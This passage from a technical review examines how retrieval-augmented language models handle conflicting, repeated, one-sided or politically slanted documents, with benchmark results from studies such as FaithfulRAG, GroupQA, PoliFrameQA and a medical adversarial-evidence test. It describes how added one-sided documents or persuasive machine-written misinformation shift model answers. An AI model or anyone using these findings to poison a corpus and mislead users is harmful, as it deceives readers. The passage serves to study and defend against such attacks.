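Models also use knowledge from training to understand what they read, so suppressing it could make them misread the documents. *FaithfulRAG* (Zhang, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) sorted errors on altered passages into answers that ignored the passage and answers that misused it. On questions from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset, an ordinary system ignored the passage 16.4% of the time and misused it 7.1% of the time. Prompting the model to follow the passage cut the first rate to 9% but raised the second to 14.1%. A method that altered decoding also cut the first rate to 9% but raised the second to 16.4%.

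The two kinds of error together came to 23.5% for the ordinary system, 23.1% with the prompt and 25.4% with altered decoding. On MuSiQue, whose questions require several facts, the totals were 18.8%, 15.4% and 21.6%. The prompt therefore helped on one dataset and made little difference on the other, while altered decoding made the total worse on both. Averaged over the four comparisons, ignoring the passage fell by 6.4 points and misreading rose by almost 6.7. (The paper's introduction gives these two averages the wrong way round.)

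Zhang and colleagues attribute the misreadings to the suppression of trained-in knowledge. The results for altered decoding fit this explanation, but the error counts don't prove it. Some passages are hard to read, and a model that used to ignore them will misread some once it starts using them. Errors from ignoring passages would then become errors from misreading them, even if the model's comprehension had not declined.

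Their own system, FaithfulRAG, keeps the trained-in knowledge and first has the model write down what it knows about the question. The system then breaks that text into separate facts, finds the parts of the documents most similar to them, and asks the model to reason about any differences before it answers. With Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy on the altered SQuAD passages rose from 69.5% to 86.3%. The improvement was smaller in *Beyond Black-Box Interventions*, a later paper by an overlapping group of researchers. With the same model, FaithfulRAG raised exact matches on SQuAD from 46.0% to 50.2% but lowered a more lenient score that gives credit for partly correct answers.

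### When a model should not defer

Nearly all of these tests reward a model for repeating a falsehood that the researchers put in the passage and count as the correct answer. This is a sensible way to measure whether a model follows its documents, but it would be a bad rule for everyday use. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that FIDES will follow a wrong or maliciously edited document as faithfully as a correct one.

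Trained-in knowledge can help when a document is obviously wrong. Longpre and colleagues made nonsensical substitutions in some passages, including one where the United Nations, instead of Saint Peter, guards the gates of heaven. When they replaced a number or date with a name, the model kept its original answer at least 83% of the time on familiar questions. This protection was accidental, because they had trained the model to answer questions from passages, not to detect nonsense.

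Ye, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing through the Conflict*, built a system for weighing documents against a model's training. It estimates whether a document is on topic, whether it is factually consistent with the question, and whether the model could answer without help. It passes these estimates to the model along with the text. A document should carry more weight when it is relevant and the model can't answer without it, and less when it contradicts something the model learned well in training. Compared with prompting alone, the system cut the rate at which misleading documents overrode the model's knowledge by 29.3 points. It also increased the rate at which good documents filled gaps in that knowledge by 21.4 points.

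This can't help with a claim the training data doesn't cover, such as the invented hot-dog-eating championship. It could also do harm when the training data is out of date. As Fouilhé and colleagues point out, Argentina's men were football world champions from 2022 until Spain beat them in the 2026 final. A model trained before that match may be very confident about Argentina but should still defer to the newspaper.

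The right response therefore depends on why the sources disagree. Cattan and colleagues sorted the queries in their benchmark, CONFLICTS, into five groups.

| What the search results contain | Queries | Example | Expected response |
|---|---|---|---|
| No conflict | 161 | When did the Titanic set sail? | Answer directly |
| Complementary information | 115 | Is public transportation faster than driving in cities? | Combine the partial answers, without presenting a debate |
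| Conflicting opinions or research | 115 | Is fasting beneficial for individuals with diabetes? | Describe the debate neutrally |
| Outdated information | 62 | How many countries have recognized same-sex marriage? | Use the most recent source |
| Misinformation | 5 | When did season 5 of Prison Break come out? | Disregard the inaccurate source |

The researchers chose queries that were likely to produce conflicts, so the counts don't show how common each group is in ordinary searches. Misinformation was rare even in this selection, and they attribute this to search engines demoting unreliable pages. Some apparent conflicts came from how the search engine cut up the text. Short extracts gave different years for when Toyota "first came", but the full articles were about different events, such as the founding of a division and the release of a car. Asking models to identify the type of conflict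 before answering substantially improved their responses, though they still made many mistakes.

A document can be wrong about the world and still be good evidence of what its author thinks. Suppose a letter claims that the congestion charge has doubled air pollution, but official measurements show that pollution has fallen. If a resident asks what people think of the charge, the model should count the letter as opposition and attribute the pollution claim to its writer. If the resident asks whether pollution has risen, the model should rely on the measurements. The methods above estimate how much weight a document deserves, but they don't distinguish between repeating a claim and reporting that someone made it.

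### When documents contradict each other

ConflictingQA, a 2024 benchmark by Alexander Wan, Eric Wallace and Dan Klein, was an early attempt to study contested questions. It paired yes-or-no questions with web pages arguing for each answer and tested how models responded to one page from each side. Real search results are less tidy and might include five pages for one answer and three for the other, with two of the five repeating the same argument.

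For *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?*, Naphade (2026) created the GroupQA dataset to study such groups. GPT-4o wrote candidate questions on 95 topics, including whether caffeine improves long-term memory and whether nuclear power counts as renewable. Naphade rewrote each question as a positive and a negative statement, searched Google for both, and had two judge models label each page's stance. Naphade kept only questions with at least one page on each side. That left 1,635 questions and 15,058 documents, about nine per question, almost evenly divided between yes and no.

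The models received only the paragraph from each page that was most similar to the question. Naphade checked 100 stance labels by hand and agreed with 99, but the labels were for whole pages, and the extracted paragraph doesn't always express the same view. One printed sample, which is supposed to argue that the diamond industry doesn't help development in mining regions, is actually a bibliography entry. The judges also rated about three quarters of the documents as weak evidence. These problems with the material may explain some of the models' apparently poor judgement.

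Naphade recorded the probability each model assigned to "yes" before and after it received the documents, and whether its answer flipped. In separate tests on 200 questions, all the added documents opposed the model's initial answer and were either distinct or paraphrases of a single document.

| Model | Average probability of "yes", before | Average probability of "yes", after | Answers flipped | Agreement with the majority of documents | Flipped by distinct opposing documents | Flipped by paraphrases |
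|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-8B | 0.551 | 0.629 | 17.1% | 73% | 67.6% | 76.5% |
| Gemini-2.5-FL | 0.640 | 0.641 | 21.5% | 68% | 63.7% | 75.6% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.681 | 0.688 | 12.1% | 69% | 62.9% | 69.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.607 | 0.671 | 10.4% | 70% | 67.3% | 73.7% |

With all the documents in the context, the models agreed with the majority stance 68% to 73% of the time. It is hard to tell how much of that agreement came from the documents, because a model can already share the majority view before reading them. Agreement is also not always desirable. Naphade deliberately included common misconceptions, and on those questions a model with good trained-in knowledge should sometimes reject the majority. The models also had to choose yes or no, while a chatbot answering freely could describe the disagreement.

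### Repetition and order

In all four models, paraphrases of one document flipped more answers than distinct documents did. The gap ranged from 6.4 points for Qwen3-32B to 11.9 for Gemini. This is strange, because five residents who independently complain about the congestion charge are better evidence of public opinion than one complaint reworded five times. Naphade compares the result to the illusory truth effect, in which people rate repeated statements as more likely to be true.

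For Llama-3.1-70B, distinct documents changed more answers than paraphrases did when there were only one or two, but paraphrases changed more as the number of documents grew. Among the answers that flipped, the change took an average of 1.67 paraphrases, compared with 1.27 distinct documents.

Two other differences may explain part of the gap. The first is that a typical question has fewer than five documents on each side, while a language model can write as many paraphrases as needed, and the context could hold up to ten documents. If the distinct documents ran out first, the paraphrases had more chances to flip the answer. The second is that a GPT-4o model wrote the paraphrases, while the distinct documents were paragraphs scraped from the web, some with little relevant content. A fairer test would use equal numbers of documents and have the same model rewrite the distinct ones.

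When the context already contained one document on each side, the models changed their answers less often and repetition lost much of its advantage. For Llama, distinct documents then had more effect than paraphrases, although paraphrases still had more effect in some of the tests on smaller models. The models flagged the contradiction in at least 89.8% of cases and correctly identified each document's stance at least 76.2% of the time. A retriever that finds only one side of the congestion charge debate would therefore also make the generator more vulnerable to repetition.

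Document order had a smaller effect. With one document on each side, Llama was 3.5% more likely to keep its initial answer when the document confirming it came first. The other models showed the same tendency. This could matter in practice because the top-ranked passage tends to share the query's stance. A question worded as if the charge has failed might retrieve a critical passage and also place it first, where it has the most influence.

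Asking the models to reason about the evidence after they had given a first answer changed the average probability of "yes" by less than half a percentage point. Naphade concludes that the reasoning was mostly a justification of an answer already reached. But asking for reasoning at that point more or less amounts to asking for a justification, so the test is weak evidence about models that reason before they answer, as most leading ones now do.

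Naphade recommends removing duplicate evidence, shuffling the documents and deliberately retrieving dissenting ones. When the question is about opinion, removing duplicates can undercount the people who hold a view. If 30 residents sign the same letter, a system could show the letter once and state how many people signed it. Shuffling evens out the effect of order only over many answers, because each answer still has some document in first place.

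### Whether larger models are harder to move

Naphade also argues that larger models respond less to documents. The evidence is a measure called plasticity, the average size of the change in a model's probability of answering "yes":

PL = (1/n) Σ |P(yes | question, documents) − P(yes | question)|

Plasticity uses absolute values so that changes in opposite directions don't cancel out. If documents move one question from 0.9 to 0.5 and another from 0.5 to 0.9, the average signed change is zero, but the plasticity is 0.4.

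Naphade reports a plasticity of 0.0074 for Llama-3.1-70B and 0.075 for DeepSeek-R1-8B, and describes the smaller model as about ten times more volatile. These figures look like signed changes. In the table above, Llama's average rises by 0.007, from 0.681 to 0.688, and DeepSeek's rises by 0.078, from 0.551 to 0.629. Elsewhere, the paper gives Llama's change as 0.074, ten times the plasticity figure, so a decimal point is probably misplaced too.

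A true plasticity of 0.0074 would also be hard to reconcile with the 12.1% of Llama's answers that flipped. Even if no other answer had moved, the flipped ones would have changed by an average of only 0.0074 / 0.121, or about 0.06, so they would have had to start very close to 50–50. That is possible, particularly as generated answers don't always match the measured probabilities, but very unlikely. The problem is even clearer for Gemini, which flipped more answers than any other model although its average probability rose by just 0.001.

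The paper's own analysis of model size points to a much higher figure. Naphade tested ten Llama and Qwen models, from 1 billion to 70 billion parameters, on 100 questions and fitted this curve:

plasticity = 0.180 × (billions of parameters)^(−0.097)

The curve gives about 0.119 for a model with 70 billion parameters, which is 16 times the reported 0.0074, and about 0.147 for one with 8 billion. On this estimate, the larger model moves about a fifth less than the smaller one, not ten times less. The fit is also loose, with size explaining about 47% of the variation.

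Model size may still have a modest effect. The 70-billion and 32-billion models flipped fewer answers than the 8-billion one, and both Longpre's and Fouilhé's groups found that larger models relied more on training when a document contradicted a fact. But the flip rates don't fall steadily with size, since Qwen3-32B flipped less often than the larger Llama, and the models also differ in their training. Even Llama-3.1-70B changed its initial answer in more than 60% of cases when all the documents opposed it.

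## How far a one-sided corpus moves the stated view

In most of the experiments on how models weigh documents, researchers picked the documents the model received. A working system uses a retriever to select them, so a few one-sided documents in a large corpus might never reach the generator, or might fill most of its context. Yang and colleagues tested retrieval and generation together by adding true but one-sided documents to a balanced corpus, asking contested questions and scoring the answers.

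### Adding true documents from one side

The test used 210 questions on 42 topics, such as whether shops should sell birth control over the counter. The corpus held about 52,000 documents, most of them unrelated to the topics. On the topics, it had 738 documents in favour, 740 against and 420 neutral. The documents for and against came from ProCon, a website that lists arguments on both sides of public debates.

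The researchers then had a language model write short new documents from ProCon's material, all for one side or all for the other. Two people checked 252 of the 588 documents and, after settling their disagreements, judged that the sources supported every claim in them. Because the documents drew on sources already used for the corpus, they probably added few new arguments. The largest version added seven documents on one side of each topic, 294 in all. These made up less than 0.6% of the corpus, but 18.9% of the documents that took a side on an average topic.

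Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 answered each question from the top five documents. The prompt asked for a direct answer in three to five sentences and told the model not to refuse or complain that the documents were insufficient. A judge model then labelled the stance of each answer. The stance score is the average label, which equals the share of answers in favour minus the share against. A score of +0.373 could mean that 37.3% of answers were in favour and the rest neutral, or that about 69% were in favour and 31% against.

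| Added documents as a share of those taking a side | Score with supporting documents added | Score with opposing documents added | Half the gap between the scores | Half the gap divided by the share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.4% | +0.115 | −0.129 | 0.122 | 1.9 |
| 11.9% | +0.230 | −0.197 | 0.214 | 1.8 |
| 14.4% | +0.297 | −0.234 | 0.266 | 1.8 |
| 18.9% | +0.373 | −0.325 | 0.349 | 1.8 |

The scores moved further with every increase, in both directions, and even the smallest addition gave a score that was statistically distinguishable from zero. (The last two columns are not in the paper.)

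### Whether the shift is proportionate

Some movement is what a representative system should produce, since the corpus really did change. Suppose the original documents split evenly, and the new ones, all in favour, make up a share r of the total. The average stance of the documents is then

r + (1 − r)/2 − (1 − r)/2 = r

So with an addition of 18.9%, answers that mirrored the corpus would average about +0.19. The measured score was +0.373, about twice that.

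That comparison assumes that the answers scored 0 before anyone added anything. With the unaltered corpus the score was +0.043, which would make the two shifts 0.330 and 0.368. But this baseline is unreliable, because Yang and colleagues reused older answers for it and had no record of which version of the model wrote them. The shift can be estimated without it. If the system already leans slightly in favour, the lean should raise both scores by about the same amount, so subtracting one from the other removes it. Half the gap between the scores is therefore a fair estimate of the shift, and it is 1.8 or 1.9 times the proportionate amount at all four levels. The true exaggeration is probably larger, because the 18.9% leaves out the neutral documents, about ten per topic, and counting them would lower the proportionate amount.

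Most of the excess seems to come from retrieval. The added documents took an average of 1.74 of the five places in the context when they were supportive and 1.42 when they were opposed, or about 32% of the places overall. If the other passages were balanced, the average stance of the context was about 0.32, close to the 0.35 in the answers. When the researchers picked five documents at random from the top 20, about 1.2 were added ones, which implies that nearly five of the seven added documents had reached the top 20. It isn't clear why they ranked so well, but they may have been easier to match to a question because they were all on topic and only 45 to 82 words long, while some of the originals ran to 361 words. The study used only one retriever, and another might rank them lower.

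Even a fair retriever could produce a score of this size, because each answer gets one of three labels and a 3–2 split in the documents can therefore count as a full +1. Suppose each of the five retrieved documents has a 59.45% chance of being a supporting one, which is the supporters' share after an 18.9% addition, and the model's answer always follows the majority. The answer is then in favour 67.3% of the time and against 32.7% of the time, for a score of 0.35.

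The match with the measured 0.35 is a coincidence. If Claude had applied this rule to the passages it actually received, where added documents took 32% of the places, the score would have been about 0.56. Claude evidently didn't follow the majority so strictly, and some of its answers were presumably neutral. But the labels limit what the score can prove, because an answer could fairly report that most of its documents favour a policy and some oppose it, and still count as +1.

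The generator matters too. Yang and colleagues gave the same retrieved documents to four other models, using the 18.9% addition.

| Generator | Supporting documents added | Opposing documents added | Half the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | +0.373 | −0.325 | 0.35 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | +0.370 | −0.424 | 0.40 |
| Gemma-4-31B | +0.318 | −0.095 | 0.21 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | +0.435 | −0.353 | 0.39 |
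| Llama-4-Maverick-17B | +0.495 | −0.314 | 0.40 |

All the models moved towards the added documents. Gemma moved about half as far as the others, which is close to a proportionate shift. Its two scores are lopsided, so it may have leaned in favour to begin with, but there is no score for Gemma on the unaltered corpus to confirm this. Gemma also had the most blocked or refused answers, up to 18 of 210, which don't count towards the score.

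### When most of the evidence is wrong

Unlike Yang's questions, where neither side is simply right, medical questions often have a right answer, so they show how far documents can push a model away from an answer it would otherwise get right. *Evaluating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Adversarial Evidence* (Amirshahi, Bigdeli and colleagues, 2025) used 27 general health questions and 22 about COVID-19 treatments. Human assessors had already labeled web documents on each question as helpful if they agreed with the medical consensus and harmful if they contradicted it.

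GPT-4.1 gave the consensus answer to 88.9% of the general questions without any documents, 98.2% with one helpful document, and 37.7% with one harmful document. A harmful document lowered GPT-5's rate from 81.6% to 43.4%. So a single web page was often enough to override an answer that the model could give correctly from training. GPT-4.1's rate fell less on the COVID-19 questions, from 86.3% to 70.3%. Amirshahi and colleagues suggest, plausibly, that developers trained models especially hard against misinformation about the pandemic, but the experiment didn't test this explanation.

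In another test, GPT-4.1 received sets of ten passages, with eight on one side and two on the other. Some of the misleading passages came from documents that a language model had written to deceive. With eight of the most persuasive of these and two helpful passages, GPT-4.1 answered about 4% of the general questions correctly, even when the wording of the question hinted at the right answer. If its answers had matched the proportion of evidence on each side, about 20% would have been right. On the COVID-19 questions, it was right 25% of the time with the same kind of misleading passage and 94% of the time with the least persuasive kind. The answer therefore depends on how persuasive the documents are and on the model's prior knowledge, as well as on the proportion of documents on each side.

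### Wording and sampling temperature

Two studies of COVID-19 research looked at whether answers pick up the language of their sources. Salari, Nunes Delfino and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Ideological Bias in RAG with Lexical Multidimensional Analysis*, collected 1,117 academic articles from 2020 to 2022. Some promoted disputed treatments such as hydroxychloroquine, and the others followed the positions of health agencies. (The second study gives the same total, but its breakdown of 116 disputed and 991 endorsed articles adds up to 1,107.)

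The researchers identified pairs of words that often occur close together, then used factor analysis, a statistical method, to group pairs that tend to appear in the same articles. An expert read the most typical articles for each group and named the "discourse" it represented. For each question, the retriever could search only articles from one discourse, so the context was deliberately one-sided. Four older models, including GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.0, answered with and without the articles, and the researchers measured how similar the answers were to the source texts.

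Retrieval usually made the answers more similar. For the articles endorsing disputed treatments, average similarity rose from 0.80 to 0.87 in meaning and from 0.66 to 0.72 in vocabulary. For articles about research ethics, neither average changed.

These numbers are weak evidence of the stated view. An answer that rejected hydroxychloroquine would share much of its vocabulary with an article promoting it, which may be why similarity was already 0.80 without retrieval. The discourses also aren't always opposing views. The statistical opposite of endorsing disputed treatments was writing about the pandemic's effects on mental health. In the paper's clearest example of a changed stance, which didn't involve retrieval, Gemini rejected a combination of hydroxychloroquine and azithromycin when asked plainly, but called it promising after the prompt described the discourse and told the model to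 reflect it.

The second study, *How Temperature Shapes Ideological Discourse in Retrieval-Augmented Generation?* (Salari, Amamou and colleagues, 2026), varied the sampling temperature, which controls how random the choice of each word is. The model divides the logits by the temperature before converting them into probabilities. In the congestion-charge example, where "support" had a logit of 2.2 and "oppose" had 2.0, the model would pick "support" 55% of the time at a temperature of 1 but 88% of the time at 0.1. A low temperature can therefore turn a slight lean into nearly the same answer every time.

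Answers were least similar to the one-sided sources at a temperature of 0.1, the lowest tested. Similarity peaked at 0.5 when the prompt described the discourse and at 0.9 with an ordinary prompt. Temperature had a statistically significant but small effect, and the choice of prompt mattered much more. Answers from retrieved articles also grew slightly longer as the temperature rose, from about 260 to 269 tokens, which may have given them more chances to share words with the sources. Salari and colleagues acknowledge that similarity scores may not be enough to judge ideological alignment and that human readers may need to check them. These results therefore don't show that a higher temperature makes a system more biased.

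### Giving each side a quota

As a remedy, Yang and colleagues also tested their filter, which selects two supporting documents, two opposing and one neutral. A small classifier labels the stance of the top 20 documents, and the software fills each quota with the highest-ranked ones. If a category is short, the software searches down to rank 50, then fills any remaining gap with the next-best document of any stance. They also told the model in the prompt that the documents may be unbalanced and that it should weigh the strongest evidence on each side even-handedly.

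With the 18.9% addition and Claude as the generator, the parts of the remedy had these effects on the stance score.

| Remedy | Supporting documents added | Opposing documents added |
|---|---|---|
| None | +0.373 | −0.325 |
| Instruction only | +0.256 | −0.291 |
| Quota only | +0.153 | +0.038 |
| Both | +0.024 | +0.019 |

The quota accounted for most of the reduction in tilt, as it also did with the 14.4% addition. An instruction to consider the other side can't supply the missing documents. With both the quota and the instruction, the other four generators scored between −0.034 and +0.063. The quota let in slightly more of the added documents than maximal marginal relevance did, but it left less tilt because it guaranteed places for documents from the other side.

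The remedy doesn't seem to make answers worse when nobody has tampered with the corpus. A judge model rated coverage of the arguments at 4.5 out of 5 with the remedy and 4.0 without it. Its ratings for support from the sources barely changed. Two human raters also preferred the coverage with the remedy, though by a smaller margin.

However, the quota depends on accurate stance labels. The classifier labelled 90.5% of the added documents correctly, and most of its errors confused support with opposition. On a question about electronic voting machines, two documents defended the machines by attacking online voting, and the classifier labelled both as opposed. The context that was meant to be balanced ended up with four supporting documents, one neutral and none opposed. It also contained four of the added documents, compared with three under ordinary retrieval.

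### When equal room misleads

Under the remedy, a score of 0 counts as success, which makes sense if the added documents are an attempt at manipulation. But if they were 294 genuine letters from residents, a representative answer would have moved by about 0.19, and the quota would have hidden a real change in opinion. The software handles both cases the same way because it selects documents by stance without checking who wrote them or why.

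The problem is worse when a corpus is lopsided for a good reason. If 95 documents say that a vaccine is safe and five say that it isn't, the quota gives the minority two of the five places, raising its share from 5% to 40%. Journalists call this false balance. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) lists it as a form of political bias because it gives the fringe view a legitimacy it hasn't earned. *Robust for the Wrong Reasons* (2026) tested whether sceptical questions about climate change would push models into presenting the consensus and its rejection as equally credible, and found that they didn't. A quota could therefore introduce an error that the generator might otherwise have avoided.

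The health study gives some idea of how much accuracy drops when helpful and misleading sources get equal space. When eight of the ten passages were helpful, GPT-4.1 answered all the general questions correctly, provided the wording didn't presuppose the wrong answer. When it received one helpful document and one of the most persuasive misleading ones, it was right less than half the time, even with wording that hinted at the right answer. The two tests used different amounts of text, so the comparison is rough, but giving both sides equal space looks like a bad policy for questions with a known answer.

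Yang and colleagues designed the quota for questions without a widely accepted answer, so this isn't a flaw in their experiment. But a public system receives every kind of question, so it needs a way to identify the contested ones before applying the quota.

One alternative is to match the corpus, as Agrawal and colleagues propose. That would keep the 95 to 5 split, but it depends on the corpus being sound. *Large language models eroding science understanding* (2026) describes chatbots that researchers built on papers from viXra, an online archive that hosts a lot of fringe science. The chatbots gave fluent, detailed answers that the researchers thought could well convince non-specialists. An answer that matched this corpus would be wrong about mainstream science, and a quota wouldn't help much either if the corpus contained no mainstream papers.

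A different rule, taken from journalism, weights each position by its evidence. *Weight-of-Evidence Strategies to Mitigate the Influence of Messages of Science Denialism* describes reporters as having to find out where most of the evidence and expert opinion lies and tell the audience, without having to determine the truth themselves. This is clearly better than counting documents for vaccine safety, but it is harder to apply to a congestion charge, because evidence can show whether traffic fell but not how much residents should mind paying.

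A system could also separate the choice of documents from the description of the debate. It could use a quota to give the generator the best arguments from each side, and then state how many documents or experts support each view. There is some evidence that readers use such a statement. In an experiment by Megan Imundo and David Rapp on news stories that presented both sides of climate change, emphasising the expert consensus reduced the weight that participants gave to the deniers (Northwestern University, 2022). Yang's extra instruction tells the model to reflect a balance between the sides if the question is contested, but doesn't ask it to report how much support each side has, so a reader can't tell whether the balance came from the corpus or the quota.

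## What answers leave out of their sources and what they add

An answer can be unbalanced even when the documents it draws on are balanced. A reply of four or five sentences has to leave out most of what five passages contain. The generator may also add claims that none of the passages support.

Suppose three newspapers all report the traffic figures from the first year of the congestion charge. The left-leaning paper adds that the leader of the campaign against the charge owns a car park. The right-leaning paper adds that the mayor got a new official car the same month. Both details are true but have little to do with whether the charge works, and each nudges the reader towards one side. Researchers call this informational bias, a slant that comes from which facts a text includes, stresses or omits. An answer can pick up this bias from its sources even when they support every sentence in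 it.

Loaded wording is easier to spot and remove, but removing it may have little effect on readers. In one experiment in *Can AI Debias the News?* (2026), a language model replaced emotive words in partisan news with milder synonyms and left the rest of the story unchanged. This had no detectable effect on how biased or trustworthy conservative readers found it. The researchers suggest that perceived bias comes mainly from how a text frames its argument.

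### Three accounts of the same story

*Can RAG-Based QA Stay Neutral?* (Lai, Zou and colleagues, 2026) introduces PoliFrameQA, a benchmark for tracing which slanted facts end up in an answer. It has 1,907 questions about American politics. Each comes with excerpts, averaging 87 words, from three articles on the same story, published by outlets that the website AllSides rates as left, centre and right. The researchers kept a question only if it could be answered from each article alone, so that gaps in one article wouldn't explain the differences between answers.

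GPT-4o-mini, an older OpenAI model, answered each question three times, using one article each time. Another model split these reference answers into about 71,400 atomic facts. About 47,000 of them appeared in the answers from at least two sides. A detector compared each remaining fact with the other two answers and estimated whether the fact could sway a reader. It labelled about 5,200 facts as biased, an average of 2.7 per question or 0.9 per side, and about 19,200 as neutral.

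People often disagree about this label. Five annotators judged each of 594 facts, and for 17.2% of the facts, at least half of those who gave a yes-or-no verdict said the fact was biased. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, a single annotator's agreement with the majority of the others was about 0.35. The detector scored 0.45 against the majority on facts held back for testing, so it is roughly as good as a person at this task. Lowering its cut-off from 0.30 to 0.25 would have led it to label another 1,731 facts as biased, a third more.

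The labels don't quite match the definition either. Under the detector's instructions, names, numbers and other specifics usually count as neutral unless they are clearly cherry-picked. The sample facts that all the annotators called biased are opinions stated as fact, such as "Rod Blagojevich undermined democracy." A plain detail like the mayor's new car might well be labeled neutral. PoliFrameQA is therefore probably better at catching slanted statements than slanted selection of facts, which is the harder problem.

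### Scoring an answer

The system under test receives the question with all three articles and writes one answer. Software splits the answer into atomic facts and checks which of the reference facts it contains. Lai and colleagues then calculate three scores:

Coverage = unbiased reference facts in the answer / all unbiased reference facts

BiasRatio = biased reference facts in the answer / all facts in the answer

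SBias = one side's biased facts in the answer / all of that side's biased facts

The unbiased facts include the shared ones, counted once each. SBias, short for selective bias, has a separate value for left, centre and right.

Say the congestion-charge story has 12 unbiased reference facts, plus two biased ones from the left-leaning paper, one from the centre paper and two from the right-leaning paper. An answer contains ten facts. Six match unbiased reference facts, one matches a biased fact from the left, two match biased facts from the right, and one matches nothing. The scores are:

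Coverage = 6/12 = 0.5

BiasRatio = 3/10 = 0.3

SBias = 1/2 = 0.5 (left), 0/1 = 0 (centre), 2/2 = 1 (right)

The answer keeps half of the ordinary information, and three in ten of its facts are slanted. It repeats all the slanted facts from the right-leaning paper but only half of those from the left-leaning one.

Lai and colleagues treat a lower SBias as better, which is reasonable for a news question with a factual answer but less clearly so when someone asks what people think. Points that only one side stresses are often part of its case, and an answer that dropped all of them could describe a bitter dispute without explaining what it was about. For representativeness, similar scores for each side would matter more than low scores.

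### Whether models amplify the slant

Four models produced these results on the full benchmark. Lai and colleagues also tested GPT-4o-mini but excluded it from the rankings because it wrote the reference answers. The last column gives the gap between the right and centre SBias scores in percentage points, with its 95% interval.

| Model | Coverage | BiasRatio | SBias, left | SBias, centre | SBias, right | Right minus centre |
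|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.476 | 0.076 | 0.552 | 0.565 | 0.596 | 3.1 (−1.3 to 7.5) |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.565 | 0.102 | 0.602 | 0.603 | 0.612 | 0.9 (−3.5 to 5.3) |
| TxGemma-9B | 0.542 | 0.108 | 0.487 | 0.485 | 0.512 | 2.7 (−1.6 to 7.2) |
| DeepSeek-7B | 0.546 | 0.109 | 0.565 | 0.524 | 0.542 | 1.8 (−2.7 to 6.1) |

The models clearly inherit informational bias, since their answers repeat around half or more of the biased facts from every side. The evidence is much weaker for the stronger claim in the paper's subtitle, "selective amplification".

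The models seem to pass on the slant in their sources more or less unchanged. Amplifying it would mean keeping biased facts at a higher rate than unbiased ones, which only Llama-2-7B does (55% to 60%, compared with 48%). TxGemma-9B, a model built for drug research, keeps unbiased facts at a higher rate, and the other two models keep both kinds at similar rates. Once duplicates are removed, biased facts make up roughly 12% of the reference facts and 8% to 11% of the facts in the answers, which doesn't suggest amplification either. That comparison is rough, because answers also contain facts that match nothing in the reference set.

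As for selectivity, all four models repeated more of the biased facts from the right than from the centre, but only by 0.9 to 3.1 points, and every interval includes zero. Reliably detecting a true gap of 2 points would take about ten times as many questions. Lai and colleagues acknowledge that no single gap is significant and rely on all four being in the same direction. However, the models answered the same questions from the same articles and were scored using the same labels, so the four results aren't independent.

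The pattern is also unstable. On the first 500 questions, Qwen2-7B repeated slightly more from the centre than from the right. When the researchers regenerated DeepSeek's answers to 100 questions with different random seeds, a gap of +11.0 points became −10.1 in one run and −6.1 in another. Only TxGemma-9B kept a positive gap every time. The models also didn't consistently repeat more from right-leaning articles than from left-leaning ones, since DeepSeek repeated more from the left.

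The wording of the questions may also contribute to the slant. The paper's main example is a question about how Dan Bishop's association with President Trump influenced his victory in a North Carolina special election. The answer credits Trump's rally with energising Republicans, and Lai and colleagues present this as a case of an answer favouring one side's facts. But the question already assumes that the association made a difference, so a model would have to dispute the question to say otherwise.

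Adding a loosely related passage from the web seems to have diluted the inherited bias slightly, but didn't remove it. The passage lowered the BiasRatio by about a point in the two models tested and slightly reduced the share of biased facts repeated from every side.

### Larger models repeat more slanted facts

Lai and colleagues also compared small and large versions of two newer models on the 500-question subset.

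| Model | Words per answer | Coverage | BiasRatio | SBias, left | SBias, centre | SBias, right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.5 | 0.387 | 0.115 | 0.463 | 0.530 | 0.558 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 97.1 | 0.373 | 0.090 | 0.543 | 0.656 | 0.617 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 64.2 | 0.359 | 0.118 | 0.411 | 0.474 | 0.457 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75.0 | 0.379 | 0.120 | 0.463 | 0.505 | 0.539 |

All six SBias scores rose with model size, by 3.1 to 12.5 points. Each score has a margin of error of 5 to 6 points, so the smaller increases could be noise, though all six are unlikely to have risen by chance. The larger models also wrote longer answers, and a longer answer has more chances to repeat a biased fact. Length can't be the whole explanation, because the extra words barely changed Coverage.

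The larger Qwen repeated more of the biased facts, but its BiasRatio fell because it also wrote much more text around them. Whether it is "more biased" depends on whether readers are affected more by the number of biased facts or by the amount of other text.

Larger models weren't consistently fairer in a related test either. In *When Bigger Isn't Better*, Huang, Maab and Yamagishi (2026) had 13 models summarise 181 news events covered by left, centre and right outlets. They scored the summaries on five measures, including how neutral the sentences were and how closely the mix of political leanings matched that of the sources. Medium-sized models tended to do best. The largest models in both studies had about 70 billion parameters, so neither study provides much evidence about the leading models of late 2026.

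In the newer models that Lai and colleagues tested, the centre articles no longer had the lowest SBias, and for Qwen2.5-72B and both Qwen3 models they had the highest. This is another reason to doubt that models consistently favour slanted facts from one side.

### Why the remedies mostly remove information

The researchers then tried four ways to reduce the bias. One prompt explained what left, centre and right reporting look like and asked for balance, and another simply asked for neutrality. The other two methods trained the model on pairs of answers, preferring the one that repeated fewer biased facts. Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, adjusts the model to make the preferred answers more likely. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, first trains a second model to score answers and then trains the original to score well. (Despite the name, an automatic score supplied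 the preferences here.)

| Model and method | Coverage | BiasRatio | SBias, left | SBias, centre | SBias, right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, ordinary | 0.447 | 0.079 | 0.512 | 0.517 | 0.579 |
| Explanation of leanings | 0.437 | 0.070 | 0.590 | 0.526 | 0.552 |
| Request for neutrality | 0.437 | 0.067 | 0.589 | 0.553 | 0.586 |
| RLHF | 0.404 | 0.064 | 0.577 | 0.667 | 0.623 |
| DPO | 0.228 | 0.026 | 0.574 | 0.627 | 0.609 |
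| Qwen2-7B, ordinary | 0.540 | 0.100 | 0.598 | 0.610 | 0.596 |
| Explanation of leanings | 0.448 | 0.071 | 0.578 | 0.564 | 0.576 |
| Request for neutrality | 0.428 | 0.067 | 0.620 | 0.555 | 0.572 |
| DPO | 0.206 | 0.024 | 0.635 | 0.692 | 0.655 |

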